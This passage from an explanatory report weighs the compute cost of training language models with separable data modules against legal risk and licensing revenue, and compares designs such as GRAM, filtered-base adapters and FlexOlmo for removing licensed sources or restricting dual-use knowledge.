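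| 20% | Never pays | 40% | 20% | 7% |

Serving the model adds a cost that grows with its popularity. A fuller version of the condition is

p > (s + u · a) / (r · q)

Here s is the compute that separation takes, r is the compute that removal takes without modules, and a is the compute that the model uses to serve customers over its whole life, all measured in training runs. The variable u is the fractional increase in compute per answer, and q is the chance that deleting the module would satisfy the order.

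If the modules add 3 percent to the compute for each answer, and serving the model over its lifetime takes twice as much compute as training it, the modules add 0.03 × 2 = 0.06 of the training compute during serving. This doubles the threshold from 6 to 12 percent. If there is also an even chance that the order concerns a source without its own module, or text that the shared weights learned from copies, q is 0.5 and the threshold becomes 24 percent. Idle modules would raise the threshold further because they occupy memory.

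A short model life makes it harder to reach any of these thresholds. If the chance of an order is 10 percent each year, a model that stays in service for six months has about a 5 percent chance of one (1 − √0.9), which is below the simplest threshold.

Nobody has a sound estimate of p. *Anthropic's IPO S1 defends fair use in acquiring & using training data* (ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld, 2026) quotes a statement in Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus that courts haven't authoritatively resolved how some copyright doctrines apply to AI training. In City AM's *OpenAI could face more hurdles for IPO than Anthropic*, Bloomberg Intelligence analyst Tamlin Bason calls the potential litigation very hard to quantify. US law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each infringed work.

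But p is the chance of an order to remove something, which is smaller than the chance of losing a lawsuit. The largest settlement so far required no change to any model, and US regulators' orders to destroy models involved much smaller products. Given this record, the risk of a removal order alone probably doesn't justify a 6 percent cost.

The 6 percent figure may be too high. In GRAM's test with 800 million weights, the filtered models averaged a compute ratio of 0.99 on general text, and GRAM and the adapters came close to that. Separation might then lose only about 1 percent of the compute, and a fairly small legal risk would justify it. But the four separated subjects made up only about 1 percent of the training text in that test, and moving a large share of the text into modules would probably lose more.

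Extra sales could matter more than legal risk. If separating the modules added 6 percent to the cost of a $500 million training run, the developer would spend an extra $30 million, half of what Google reportedly pays Reddit in a year. It would recover that cost if selling different modules to different customers brought in $30 million more, even if no court ordered a removal.

### Which motive favours which design

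| Motive | What removal has to achieve | Design it favours |
|---|---|---|
| A licence that can end | Strict removal, if the contract rules out continued use | Adapters on a filtered base |
| An owner who can't share its text | Strict removal, with training on the owner's machines | FlexOlmo or FlexMoRE |
| An order against memorised text | The model can no longer recite it | Filtering or unlearning, plus a search for copies |
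| An order to destroy weights trained on a source | Strict removal | Adapters on a filtered base, or FlexOlmo |
| Restricted access to dual-use knowledge | Loss of the capability, and resistance to relearning | GRAM or adapters |
| Cheaper deployment | Nothing | EMO |

Publishers and safety teams would therefore not necessarily pay for the same method. GRAM with its main settings would suit a safety team, but not a publisher whose contract requires strict removal.

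Adapters on a filtered base could serve both purposes, because they allow strict removal and restrict a subject about as well as GRAM does. If data-assigned experts reach a frontier model, they will probably be a handful of adapters for a few large licensors and one or two dangerous subjects.

GRAM would still be the better choice where a developer can't label much of the dangerous text, or where customers need several modules at once. Adapters combine poorly, which is a problem for a business that relies on them, because the customer with rights to all the licensed text is likely to be the one paying most. The developer could train another adapter on all that text, but would have to retrain it whenever an owner withdrew.
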